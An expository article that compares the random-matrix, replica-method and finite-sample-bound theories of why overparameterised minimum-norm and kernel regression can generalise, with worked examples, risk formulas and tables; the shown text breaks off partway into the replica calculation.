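# Three theories of generalisation in overparameterised regression: Hastie et al., Canatar et al. and Bartlett et al. compared

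## What is being predicted, and why did the results surprise people?

Regression means predicting a number, such as a house price, from other measured numbers, called features. Linear regression, the simplest form, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients are estimated from past examples. A regression is overparameterised when it has more coefficients than examples, and it can then usually reproduce every example exactly, including measurement errors. Statistics textbooks long warned that a model that fits its examples this closely would predict new cases badly.

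An overparameterised regression model sometimes predicts new data well. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups worked out when, and how well, by analysing the fitted model's error on new data. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, used random-matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler proved upper and lower bounds on the error that hold for a finite number of examples.

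### Fitting with too many coefficients

Suppose there are n examples, or samples, and each has p features. Write x for the list of features of one sample, β for the true coefficients, and xᵀβ for the sum x₁β₁ + … + x_pβ_p. The response is

y = xᵀβ + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². It stands for everything about y that the features do not determine. The features average zero too, which is only a convenience. Their variances and correlations fill a p × p table, the covariance matrix Σ. Rotating the axes in the right way makes the features uncorrelated, and their variances along the new axes, sorted from the largest down, are the eigenvalues s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of Σ. This list is the covariance spectrum. A great deal in all three papers turns on how fast it falls off.

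The n samples form the rows of a table X, and the n responses form a column y. Least squares finds the coefficients b that minimise ‖y − Xb‖², where ‖·‖² means the sum of squares. With fewer features than samples, there is normally one best b, and it leaves some error. When the number of features p is greater than n, there are more unknowns than equations. Unless some samples duplicate one another, infinitely many b then fit every sample exactly, and the least-squares criterion does not distinguish between them. A problem is underparameterised when the ratio γ = p/n is below 1 and overparameterised when it is above 1.

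The smallest overparameterised case has one sample and two features. Suppose the features are (2, 1), the true coefficients are (1, 1) and the noise is 2, so that y = 3 + 2 = 5. Any coefficients (b₁, b₂) with 2b₁ + b₂ = 5 fit the sample exactly. These include (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (100, −195), the last of which would make absurd predictions for almost any other input.

The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, the point on that line closest to the origin. Here it is (2, 1), with length √5, about 2.24. It points in the same direction as the sample because any part of b at right angles to the sample adds length without changing the fit.

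Ridge regression arrives at the same place from another side. It minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

so that λ, the ridge, sets a price on the length of b. In the example the answer is (2, 1) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). At λ = 5 this gives (1, 0.5), which predicts 2.5 for a sample whose response was 5. As λ shrinks to zero the answer slides out to (2, 1). Hence the other name for minimum-norm interpolation, ridgeless regression.

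Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, finds the shortest solution without being told to if it starts at zero. It repeatedly moves b in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. For least squares, each step adds tXᵀ(y − Xb) to b, where t is a small step size. In the example, starting at (0, 0) with t = 0.1, b moves to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875), halving the remaining error each time as it approaches (2, 1). Every step is a multiple of the sample, so b is too. With more samples, b is always a weighted sum of the samples, and only one vector of this form fits the data exactly, which is the shortest solution. Hastie and colleagues give this argument for any step size up to one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is 1/5 in the example.

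The starting point matters, though, because gradient descent never changes the part of the initial b that lies outside the span of the data, as Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) note in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*. Starting from (1, −2), which is at right angles to the sample, gradient descent ends at (3, −1), which also fits exactly but has length 3.16. Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty. One step from zero landed on (1, 0.5), the ridge solution at λ = 5, though with many samples the match is close rather than exact.

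### The error, and its two parts

Even someone who knew β would predict the response at a new point x₀, one not used in the fitting, with an average squared error of σ² because of the noise. The excess risk is the additional average squared error from using the fitted coefficients β̂ instead of β, which equals the average of (x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)² over new points.

It splits in two. Hold the training features fixed and imagine drawing the noise afresh many times, refitting each time. The fitted coefficients scatter around an average. The bias is the squared error of that average fit, and the variance is what the scatter adds. For the minimum-norm interpolator both have exact expressions, which Hastie and colleagues recall as standard:

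bias = βᵀΠΣΠβ

variance = (σ²/n) · Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ)

The symbol Π stands for a projection that keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to every training sample, so Πβ is the part of the true coefficient vector β that lies in directions the training samples don't cover. The interpolator sets that part to zero. The Σ in the middle weights the resulting error by how much new points vary in those directions, so a wrong coefficient on an almost constant feature adds little to the prediction error.

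In the variance, Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the superscript + marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged. If the training samples vary only slightly along some direction, Σ̂ has a small eigenvalue there. The inverse of that eigenvalue is large, so matching the responses magnifies the noise.

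In the example, let the noise variance σ² be 4 and the two features be uncorrelated with variance 1. Without noise, the response would be 3 and the fit would be (1.2, 0.6), which differs from the true coefficients (1, 1) by (0.2, −0.4). The bias is therefore 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Noise of size ε shifts the fit by (0.4ε, 0.2ε), which has squared length 0.2ε². Since ε² averages 4, the variance is 0.8, and the excess risk is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 2, so the model does better than that even though it fits its one noisy observation exactly.

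If the feature variances change to 4 and 1, the fit stays the same, but the bias becomes 4 × 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.32 and the variance becomes 4 × (4 × 0.16 + 0.04) = 2.72. The error from always predicting zero rises to 5.

The same arithmetic helps explain why extra coefficients can help. If the one sample has p features of variance 1 that all happen to equal 1, fitting a noise of ε shifts each coefficient by only ε/p. The squared length of the shift is then ε²/p, and the variance is σ²/p, which is 0.04 with a hundred features. The model still reproduces the noise in full at the training point, but the noise is spread so thinly over the coefficients that it barely changes the prediction at a new point whose features point in a different direction.

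By comparison, a model with a single feature equal to 0.1 must get its coefficient wrong by 20 to absorb a noise of 2. The danger is greatest when a model has just enough coefficients to fit the data, because only one choice of coefficients fits, however large their errors. Adding more coefficients also increases the bias. The samples span n directions out of p, and Hastie et al. point out that this share of the space shrinks as p grows, so more of β falls in the part the data don't cover. Whether the added bias outweighs the reduced sensitivity to noise depends on Σ, β and σ², and can be calculated from their risk formulas.

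### Kernel regression is linear regression on other features

Canatar et al. study kernel regression, which at first seems to have no coefficients. A kernel K(x, x′) scores how similar two inputs are. Common choices are the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2w²), and the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), where w is the width. The fitted function is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each of the n training inputs, and the n weights are found by solving n linear equations.

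The coefficients are there all the same. Every kernel has eigenfunctions φ_i, functions that come back unchanged except for a factor s_i when one averages them against the kernel:

average over x′ of K(x, x′)φ_i(x′) = s_i φ_i(x).

For inputs spread evenly round a circle, and a kernel that depends only on distance, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and for the kernels above the factors s_i shrink as the waves get faster. Canatar and colleagues take the functions ψ_i = √s_i · φ_i as features. A function in the kernel's repertoire is then a sum b₁ψ₁ + b₂ψ₂ + …, its squared norm is b₁² + b₂² + …, and kernel regression is ridge regression on these features, or ridgeless regression when the penalty goes to zero. (They scale the penalty differently: their ridge parameter is n times the λ used here.)

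Eigenfunctions are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, so the feature ψ_i has mean square s_i. The eigenvalues of a kernel can therefore replace the covariance spectrum in every formula. For example, the kernel K(x, x′) = xᵀx′ gives ordinary linear regression, and its eigenvalues for the two features with variances 4 and 1 are 4 and 1. Most kernels have infinitely many eigenvalues, so the regression has infinitely many coefficients. With either of the two kernels above, it can fit any set of responses exactly as long as no two inputs coincide.

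Hastie and colleagues, in their linear model, and Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler all assume that the features are linear mixtures of independent quantities. This assumption does not generally carry over to kernel features. On the circle, for example, the features cos θ and cos 2θ are uncorrelated but not independent, because cos 2θ equals 2cos²θ − 1 and is therefore determined by cos θ.

### The warning and the experiments

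Textbooks advised against using too many coefficients. A model with few coefficients misses real structure, and a model with many fits the noise in its sample, so test error plotted against the number of coefficients should trace a U, and the best choice is near the bottom. Learning theory reached the same advice through bounds. In a typical bound, the gap between training and test error is at most about √(c/n), where n is the number of training examples and c measures capacity, roughly the variety of patterns the model could fit. Such a bound gives no guarantee for a model that can fit anything. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook with Trevor Hastie as first author, states that a model with no training error "is overfit to the training data" and will usually predict poorly.

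There were known exceptions. A method that gives each new case the label of its nearest training example has zero training error, and a 1967 result shows that, with enough data, its error on new cases is at most twice the best achievable. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* recounts that the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily overparameterised neural networks do not overfit. But these were treated as curiosities until *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported a simple test.

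Zhang et al. (2017) trained standard image-recognition networks on the true labels and then on random ones. One network had 1,649,402 parameters and was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images with both sets of labels. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels without explicit regularisation, and 9.78% after training on the random labels, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

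Capacity was identical in the two runs, so a bound that depends only on capacity is the same for both. Random labels force a high test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if these networks were in effect simple models, random labels would have forced a high training error too. The training error was not high, so the networks are not simple in that sense, yet they predict well on natural data.

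Zhang and colleagues also had a less noticed result that is closer to the subject here. They solved the kernel equations exactly, with no ridge, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2%. Adding a ridge did not improve it. So models other than deep networks can also fit the training data exactly and predict well. A small norm does not fully explain this. When Zhang and colleagues passed the images through a wavelet transform before fitting, the error halved to 0.6%, even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The norm is useful for ranking exact fits within one set of features, but it is a poor guide to which features to use.

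The labels of CIFAR-10 and MNIST are nearly all correct, so fitting them exactly means fitting very little noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted growing shares of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks' test error climbed steadily, which suggests that fitting noise harmed their generalisation. Belkin, Ma and Mandal added known amounts of label noise to six real datasets and two synthetic ones, and found that interpolating kernel machines stayed close to the lowest error the noise allowed. Mikhail Belkin's later review, *Fit without fear* (2021), shows the Laplace kernel staying near that optimum even with 80% of the labels corrupted.

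This is strong evidence, but it concerns classification error, which is less sensitive to noise than the squared error that the three theories predict. A classifier only has to rank the right class first, so noise can distort the fitted function a good deal before any decision changes. Belkin and colleagues also proved that for smooth kernels such as the Gaussian, the norm of a solution that fits noisy labels must grow almost exponentially with the number of samples. Most existing guarantees for kernels depended on that norm, so they became uninformative in the cases where kernel machines were predicting well.

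*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reported the experiment that gave the field its best-known picture. They took 10,000 MNIST digits, computed N random waves of the pixel values as features, and fitted the labels by least squares, choosing the minimum-norm solution when there was more than one. As N increased, test error first traced the familiar U, falling and then rising to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model can only just fit the data. At that peak it was useless as a classifier. Past the peak, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. The limit of infinitely many waves, which is regression with a Gaussian kernel, had the lowest test error.

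They named the pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees. When a two-layer network was trained on 4,000 images from ten classes, its test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, one for each number it had to fit (ten per image).

Belkin and colleagues proposed that a richer model can fit the data exactly in more ways, so a smoother fit is available. For ten points on a line, 40 random features gave a jagged curve with a norm of about 695, and 4,000 features gave a smoother one with a norm of about 159. On MNIST, too, the norm peaked where the error did. This explanation is consistent with the one-sample arithmetic above, but it is qualitative. They made it mathematically precise only for data without noise, and the observations were puzzling because of noise.

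The peak was known before the term "double descent" existed. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites 1989 work by physicists on the "pseudo-inverse solution", another name for the minimum-norm interpolator. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the pattern because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularisation, and a ridge penalty flattens the peak.

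### Three papers

The field still lacked a way to calculate the error from the spectrum, the target and the noise. Hastie, Andrea Montanari, Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani took up this problem for p and n of comparable size. They wanted the whole curve of risk against γ, and the conditions under which its lowest point lies beyond γ = 1. They submitted their paper to the *Annals of Statistics* in June 2019, and it was published in April 2022 after a long revision. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler worked concurrently and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. They asked a narrower and more demanding question, namely for which covariance spectra the excess risk of an interpolator of noisy data becomes negligible. Their answer uses two effective ranks, which measure how many low-variance directions the data have. Abdulkadir Canatar, Blake Bordelon and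 Cengiz Pehlevan followed a year later, with a preprint in 2020 and a paper in *Nature Communications* in May 2021. They wanted a formula for the learning curve, the error as a function of n, that could be applied to an actual kernel and dataset, partly because certain very wide neural networks behave like kernel regressions.

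## What do Hastie and colleagues derive from random-matrix theory?

The exact expressions for bias and variance depend on the training features, so their values change with every new dataset. In a large regression, however, the error barely differs between two datasets from the same source. Hastie and colleagues use random-matrix theory to find the value the error approaches, and so replace the exact expressions with non-random formulas.

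### The proportional limit

In classical statistics, the number of features p is fixed while the number of samples n grows. The sample covariance Σ̂ then approaches the true covariance Σ, and the excess risk of least squares falls to zero. In the proportional limit, n and p grow together and their ratio p/n approaches a constant γ. Each entry of Σ̂ still approaches the matching entry of Σ, with an error of about 1/√n, but the errors add up across the p² entries, so Σ̂ as a whole does not approach Σ.

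The eigenvalues show how large the discrepancy is. Isotropic features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, so every eigenvalue of Σ equals 1. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the distribution of the eigenvalues of Σ̂ for this case in 1967. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². With five samples per feature (γ = 0.2), they run from 0.31 to 2.09 instead of all equalling 1. With two features per sample (γ = 2), half of the eigenvalues are zero, because n samples span only n directions, and the rest lie between 0.17 and 5.83.

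This explains the peak in double descent. As γ approaches 1 from either side, the lower end of the interval approaches zero, and at γ = 1.1 it is 0.0024. The variance contains the inverses of these eigenvalues, so it grows without bound.

The other tool is the resolvent, the matrix (Σ̂ + zI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and z a small positive number. It has the same eigenvectors as Σ̂, and it turns each eigenvalue ŝ of Σ̂ into 1/(ŝ + z). Its use becomes clear on multiplying it by z and letting z shrink. An eigenvalue of zero gives z/(0 + z) = 1, and any positive eigenvalue gives a number that goes to 0. So z(Σ̂ + zI)⁻¹ turns into Π, the projection onto the directions that the samples miss, which is the matrix in the formula for the bias. The average of 1/(ŝ + z) over all p eigenvalues is the Stieltjes transform, and for isotropic features the Marchenko–Pastur law gives it in closed form:

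m(z) = [γ − 1 − z + √((1 − γ + z)² + 4γz)] / (2γz).

### Features of equal variance

Stay with isotropic features and write r² for ‖β‖². Always predicting zero has an excess risk of r², the null risk.

Below γ = 1 the samples cover every direction, so Π is zero and there is no bias. The variance is (σ²/n) · Tr(Σ̂⁻¹), and the trace is p times the average of 1/ŝ. Letting z go to zero in m(z) gives 1/(1 − γ) for that average, so

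variance = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1.

Unequal feature variances would not change this result. Features with covariance Σ are isotropic features multiplied by Σ^½, so the factors of Σ cancel in Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ). Neither the spectrum of Σ nor the target affects the excess risk when there are fewer features than samples.

Above γ = 1, Hastie and colleagues turn the data table on its side. The n × n matrix XXᵀ/p has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Σ̂, apart from a factor of p/n. It is also the sample covariance of a problem with n features and p samples, whose ratio is 1/γ and therefore below 1. Substituting 1/γ for γ in the previous result gives

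variance = σ²(1/γ)/(1 − 1/γ) = σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The limit is accurate at moderate sizes. For Gaussian features, the average variance is exactly σ²n/(p − n − 1). With n = 200, p = 400 and σ² = 1, this is 1.005, and the limiting formula gives 1.

The bias follows from symmetry. Gaussian isotropic features favour no direction, so the average squared length of Πβ depends on the length of β and not on where it points. Now point β along each of the p axes in turn. The average is the same every time, and the p averages add up to r² times the trace of Π. That trace is p − n, the number of directions the samples miss. Each average is therefore r²(p − n)/p, which gives

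bias = r²(1 − 1/γ) for γ > 1.

In the one-sample example of the previous section, with r² = 2, n = 1 and p = 2, this average is 1. The actual bias was 0.2, because the sample (2, 1) happened to point in nearly the same direction as β = (1, 1). With many samples and features, such chance deviations disappear. Non-Gaussian features lack the exact symmetry, but the resolvent gives the same answer, since z · m(z) approaches 1 − 1/γ as z shrinks.

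For r² = 5 and σ² = 1 the formulas give these values:

| γ = p/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The error descends a second time past the peak. It drops below the null risk of 5 at γ = 1.25, reaches a local minimum of about 3.47 at γ ≈ 1.81, and then climbs slowly back towards 5. In general, the minimum lies at γ = r/(r − σ), where the excess risk is 2rσ − σ². It exists only if the signal is stronger than the noise (r² > σ²). Otherwise, the interpolator is worse than predicting zero at every γ above 1.

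This is a weak argument for overparameterisation, because the lowest error above γ = 1 is fourteen times the error at γ = 0.2. The norm of the solution is a poor guide to the error here. The squared norm converges to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which falls from 14.5 at γ = 1.1 to 4.0 at the local minimum and 0.61 at γ = 10. Beyond the local minimum, the norm keeps shrinking while the error rises, because a solution close to zero captures little of the signal. Belkin and colleagues' account of the second descent, in which extra features allow a smaller and smoother solution, therefore holds in this model only up to γ ≈ 1.81.

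The model also puts large p at a disadvantage. It keeps r² fixed, so the features contain the whole signal however few there are, and a larger p adds coefficients to estimate without adding information. Showing when more features help requires a model in which features differ in variance or in the information they contain about the response.

### Features of unequal variance

When the eigenvalues of Σ differ, the error depends on the direction of β. It depends on the eigenvalues and this direction only through two distributions. H is the distribution of the eigenvalues s₁, …, s_p, each weighted equally. G is the distribution of the same eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of ‖β‖² that lies along its eigenvector. If β lies entirely along high-variance directions, G puts all its weight on the large eigenvalues. E_H and E_G denote averages under H and G.

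For γ above 1, the calculation starts by solving one equation for a positive number c₀:

1 − 1/γ = E_H[1/(1 + c₀γs)].

The right-hand side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as c₀ grows, so there is exactly one solution, and a computer finds it easily. Then set

A = E_H[s²/(1 + c₀γs)²] and B = E_H[s/(1 + c₀γs)²].

The predicted errors of the minimum-norm interpolator are

bias = ‖β‖² · (1 + γc₀A/B) · E_G[s/(1 + c₀γs)²]

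variance = σ² · γc₀A/B.

For isotropic features, every s is 1. The equation then gives c₀ = 1/(γ(γ − 1)), A and B are equal, and the two formulas reduce to the correct isotropic results, r²(1 − 1/γ) and σ²/(γ − 1). The 2020 preprint by Hastie and colleagues mistakenly omits c₀ from the variance, and both the preprint and the journal version misprint c₀ as γ(γ − 1) for the isotropic case. At γ = 2 and σ² = 1, the correct variance is 1, but omitting c₀ gives 2 and using the misprinted c₀ gives 4.

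The formulas become easier to read in terms of λ_* = 1/(γc₀), the effective ridge. The equation for c₀ then says that the sum of s_i/(s_i + λ_*) over all features equals n. Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, write the errors in this form. With β_i for the component of β along the i-th eigenvector and df₂ for the sum of s_i²/(s_i + λ_*)²,

bias = Σ s_iβ_i² · (λ_*/(s_i + λ_*))² / (1 − df₂/n)

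variance = σ² · df₂/(n − df₂).

On average, the fit misses a fraction λ_*/(s_i + λ_*) of β_i. It recovers coefficients almost fully in directions with variance far above λ_* and shrinks them nearly to zero in directions with variance far below it. A ridge penalty shrinks coefficients in the same way, but here λ_* is positive even though the actual penalty λ is zero. Canatar and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for kernels.

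The proof begins with a positive ridge λ and uses a theorem on resolvents by Antti Knowles and Jun Yin. For purposes like this one, the random matrix λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ behaves like the fixed matrix λ_*(Σ + λ_*I)⁻¹, which is called its deterministic equivalent. The bias is harder to handle than a single resolvent because it has the form λ²βᵀRΣRβ, with Σ between two copies of the resolvent R. Hastie and colleagues add a small multiple η of λΣ inside the inverse and differentiate with respect to η, which produces this product. The added term also changes the effective ridge slightly, which produces the factor 1/(1 − df₂/n).

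An example shows how much the direction of β can matter. Let γ = 2 and σ² = 1, and let half of the features have variance 4 and the other half variance 1/4. The equation gives λ_* = 1, the same as for isotropic features at this γ. The ratio df₂/n is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the variance is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.13, roughly twice the isotropic value. Suppose the null risk is 5, as before. If the signal lies entirely in the high-variance features, the bias is 5 × 0.2²/0.32 = 0.63 and the excess risk is 2.75. If it lies entirely in the low-variance features, the bias is 5 × 0.8²/0.32 = 10 and the excess risk is about 12.1. Isotropic features gave 3.5, so unequal variances can make the interpolator better or much worse, depending on β. In the second case it does worse than predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 5.

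When β has no preferred direction, G equals H and the bias simplifies to r²/(c₀γ²). For example, suppose every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. Then all eigenvalues except one very large one equal 1 − ρ, and the excess risk is r²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1). Correlation lowers the bias without changing the variance, because the interpolator learns almost perfectly the component that all features share.

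Several papers contributed to these formulas. Dicker computed the risk of ridge regression for isotropic Gaussian features in 2016. In 2018 Dobriban and Wager allowed any covariance but assumed a β without a preferred direction, and the first version of the paper by Hastie and colleagues, from 2019, kept that assumption. Wu and Xu removed it in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020), requiring instead that the pairs of eigenvalue and squared coefficient approach a joint limiting distribution. With 300 samples and 600 features, their formula matched the simulated error whether the large coefficients belonged to the high-variance features, the low-variance ones or a random selection. Richards and colleagues independently removed the assumption in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020), where β is random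 and its variance along each eigenvector is a fixed function of the eigenvalue. The later revision of the paper by Hastie and colleagues needs only H and G, and it adds an error bound for finite n and p.

### How close the formula is to the error

The bound requires the features to be a linear transformation, x = Σ^½z, of independent quantities z with mean zero, variance 1 and bounded higher moments. For some constant M, all eigenvalues of Σ and the ratio p/n must lie between 1/M and M, and p/n must differ from 1 by at least 1/M.

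Then, with probability very close to 1, the interpolator's bias differs from its predicted value by at most C‖β‖²/n^(1/7), and its variance by at most C/n^(1/7). C depends on the spectrum and the target only through M. For the limit alone, without a rate, it is enough that H and G converge and that the entries of z are identically distributed with slightly more than four finite moments.

A rate of n^(−1/7) is very slow. The factor is 0.47 at n = 200 and reaches 0.1 only at ten million samples. The exponent comes from the method of proof. For ridge regression with a fixed positive λ, Hastie and colleagues obtain an error of nearly n^(−1/2), which is about the size of ordinary random fluctuations. But their bound has λ in the denominator for the bias and λ² for the variance, so it fails at λ = 0. They therefore approximate the interpolator by ridge regression with a small λ, which adds an error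 proportional to λ. Choosing λ = n^(−1/7) keeps both errors small. They expect the true rate for the interpolator to be n^(−1/2) as well. Their simulations with Gaussian features support this, as the errors already follow the limiting curves at n = 200.

A more serious limitation is that the error is additive. Cheng and Montanari point out that if the excess risk is close to zero, an error of C/n^(1/7) can be larger than the excess risk. This does not happen under Hastie et al.'s assumptions, because with p/n bounded and the eigenvalues bounded away from zero, the limiting bias and variance are both strictly positive. But these assumptions exclude the cases in which fitting noise becomes harmless as n grows, as well as the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, whose eigenvalues shrink to zero. Cheng and Montanari later proved a version with a multiplicative error, in which the actual risk is the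 predicted risk times a factor close to 1. It holds even for infinitely many features, provided the spectrum meets certain conditions.

With n and p still proportional, Han and Xu (2026) show in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* that the interpolator's coefficients are distributed like those of a ridge estimator in a simpler problem with Gaussian noise. The penalty in that problem solves the same equation as λ_*, so the effective ridge describes the distribution of the whole fitted vector, not only its average squared error.

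### When the lowest error lies beyond γ = 1

In the isotropic model, error was lowest at small γ. Hastie and colleagues give two models in which an interpolator can have the lowest error.

In the first, the regression uses only some of the relevant features. The response is y = xᵀβ + wᵀθ + noise, where the analyst observes x but not w, and all features are independent with variance 1. Since w is independent of x, the term wᵀθ acts as additional noise with variance ‖θ‖². Let r² now stand for the total signal ‖β‖² + ‖θ‖², and κ for the fraction of it that the observed features carry. The isotropic formulas apply after two substitutions: r²κ in place of r², and σ² + r²(1 − κ) in place of σ². The missing signal r²(1 − κ) also enters directly, because no fit can recover it from x. Measured against a predictor that knows w as well, the risk for γ > 1 is

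r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + r²(1 − κ))/(γ − 1).

Adding features raises κ, so it now supplies information as well as coefficients. Hastie and colleagues let the missing fraction 1 − κ shrink as (1 + γ)^(−a). A small a means that the signal is spread over very many features, and a large a means that the first few carry most of it. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the lowest risk on each side of γ = 1 is as follows:

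| a | Lowest risk for γ < 1 | Lowest risk for γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 (no features at all) | 4.62 at γ ≈ 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.59 at γ ≈ 0.2 | 4.09 at γ ≈ 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.22 at γ ≈ 0.4 | 3.52 at γ ≈ 1.9 |

For a = 2, the minimum risk at γ ≈ 2.8 consists of 0.35 from missing signal, 2.97 from bias and 0.76 from variance. At γ = 0.2, missing signal alone contributes 3.47. Interpolation therefore gives lower risk when a small model would omit too much of the signal. The gain is modest, and the risk rises again at large γ because independent features do not help the fit find the signal among many directions.

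The latent-space model removes that obstacle. Each sample has d hidden variables z, and the response is y = θᵀz plus noise. The analyst sees p features, and each is a different linear combination of the hidden variables with noise of variance 1 added:

x_j = w_jᵀz + u_j.

If W is the matrix whose rows are the vectors w_j, the covariance of the features is Σ = I + WWᵀ, and the best coefficients β lie in the span of the columns of W. For simplicity, Hastie and colleagues take W to stretch all d hidden directions equally. Then d eigenvalues of Σ equal 1 + μp/d, where μ is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single feature, and the other p − d equal 1. β lies entirely in the span of the eigenvectors with the larger eigenvalue, so G puts all its weight on that eigenvalue. When the hidden variables are Gaussian, this is exactly a linear model that the general theorem covers.

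Each additional feature is another noisy measurement of the same d hidden variables. As p grows, the large eigenvalues grow too, and the measurement noise averages out. In simulations with d = 20, μ = 1 and up to 400 samples, the error falls steadily as γ increases past 1 and is lowest at the largest γ. For n = 400, ‖θ‖ = 1 and no noise in the response, the general formula gives an excess risk of about 0.027 with 800 features and 0.0027 with 8,000, after which it levels off near 0.0026. The error of even the best linear predictor falls, from 0.024 to 0.0025, because more features determine the hidden variables more precisely. At large γ, a positive ridge no longer improves on interpolation.

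Of the linear models in the paper, this one has error curves most like those of neural networks, which also keep falling as the network grows. Montanari (2025) uses it as the first regression example in his lecture *Overparametrized models*. Its error keeps falling because the features are redundant and the target depends on what they share, neither of which is true of isotropic features.

### Features from a random neural network

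The features inside a neural network are not linear mixtures of independent quantities. They matter here because, when training changes a very wide network's weights only slightly, the network's output is nearly linear in those changes, with features that are nonlinear functions of the input. Hastie and colleagues therefore test their formula on a simplified case. An input z of d independent Gaussian numbers passes through one layer of random weights W and then through a function φ, the activation, applied to each entry:

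x = φ(Wz).

The p features are far from independent. For a quadratic activation, the first 2d features are enough to reconstruct z, which determines the remaining features.

The theorem concerns purely nonlinear activations φ. For a standard Gaussian g, φ(g) must have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with g. An example is φ(t) = 1.66(|t| − 0.80). When n, p and d grow in proportion and the ridge then goes to zero, the variance for γ > 1 approaches σ²/(γ − 1), and the bias, averaged over a random β with no preferred direction, approaches r²(1 − 1/γ). These are the same formulas as in the isotropic case, and they do not depend on d. In simulations with n = 200, the variance followed the same curve for d = 100, 200, 300 and 400.

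Part of the reason is that the covariance matrix of the features is close to the identity. The covariance between two features is a power series in w_i · w_j, the inner product of their weight vectors. The conditions on φ remove the constant and linear terms, and the next term, (w_i · w_j)², is only about 1/d. The proof also has to show that only the covariance matters, even though the features are strongly dependent. Probabilists call this kind of result universality.

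The journal version by Hastie and colleagues extends the variance result to activations with a linear part. The variance then matches that of a linear model with covariance (1 − c₁)I + c₁WWᵀ, where c₁ measures the size of the linear part. Up to scale, this is the covariance of the latent-space model, where the nonlinear part of φ corresponds to the measurement noise. Song Mei and Montanari later computed the bias as well. Hastie and colleagues do not expect such equivalences to hold for every kind of data, and specifically not when the input z has few dimensions.

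## What do Canatar and colleagues say decides how fast a kernel learns?

Canatar and colleagues derive a learning curve that depends only on the kernel's eigenvalues s_i, the target's coefficients β_i, the noise variance σ² and the ridge. Their formula has the same form as those of Hastie and colleagues, which need a finite list of features and a ratio p/n. Most kernels have infinitely many features, all functions of the same input, so the ratio is not meaningful and the independence assumption fails. Canatar and colleagues instead used the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. It applies more widely but does not give a rigorous proof.

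Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) had already derived most of the formula for labels without noise in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*. They derived it in two ways, one using the replica method and the other using a method from the study of Gaussian processes (random functions that serve as a starting assumption in regression). The 2021 paper extends the formula to noisy labels and to targets that the kernel can only partly express. It also adds a measure of how well a kernel suits a task.

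### The replica calculation

H(b) is the ridge objective for coefficient vector b, divided by 2λ. Ridge regression picks the b with the lowest H, whereas the replica calculation gives every b a weight exp(−H(b)/T), where T acts as a temperature. At high T the weight is spread over many coefficient vectors, and as T falls to zero it all moves to the ridge solution. The integral of the weights over all b is the partition function Z, and −T log Z is the free energy.

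Differentiating the free energy gives the error. If we add J times the excess risk of b to the exponent, the derivative of log Z with respect to J at J = 0 is the excess risk averaged over the weights.

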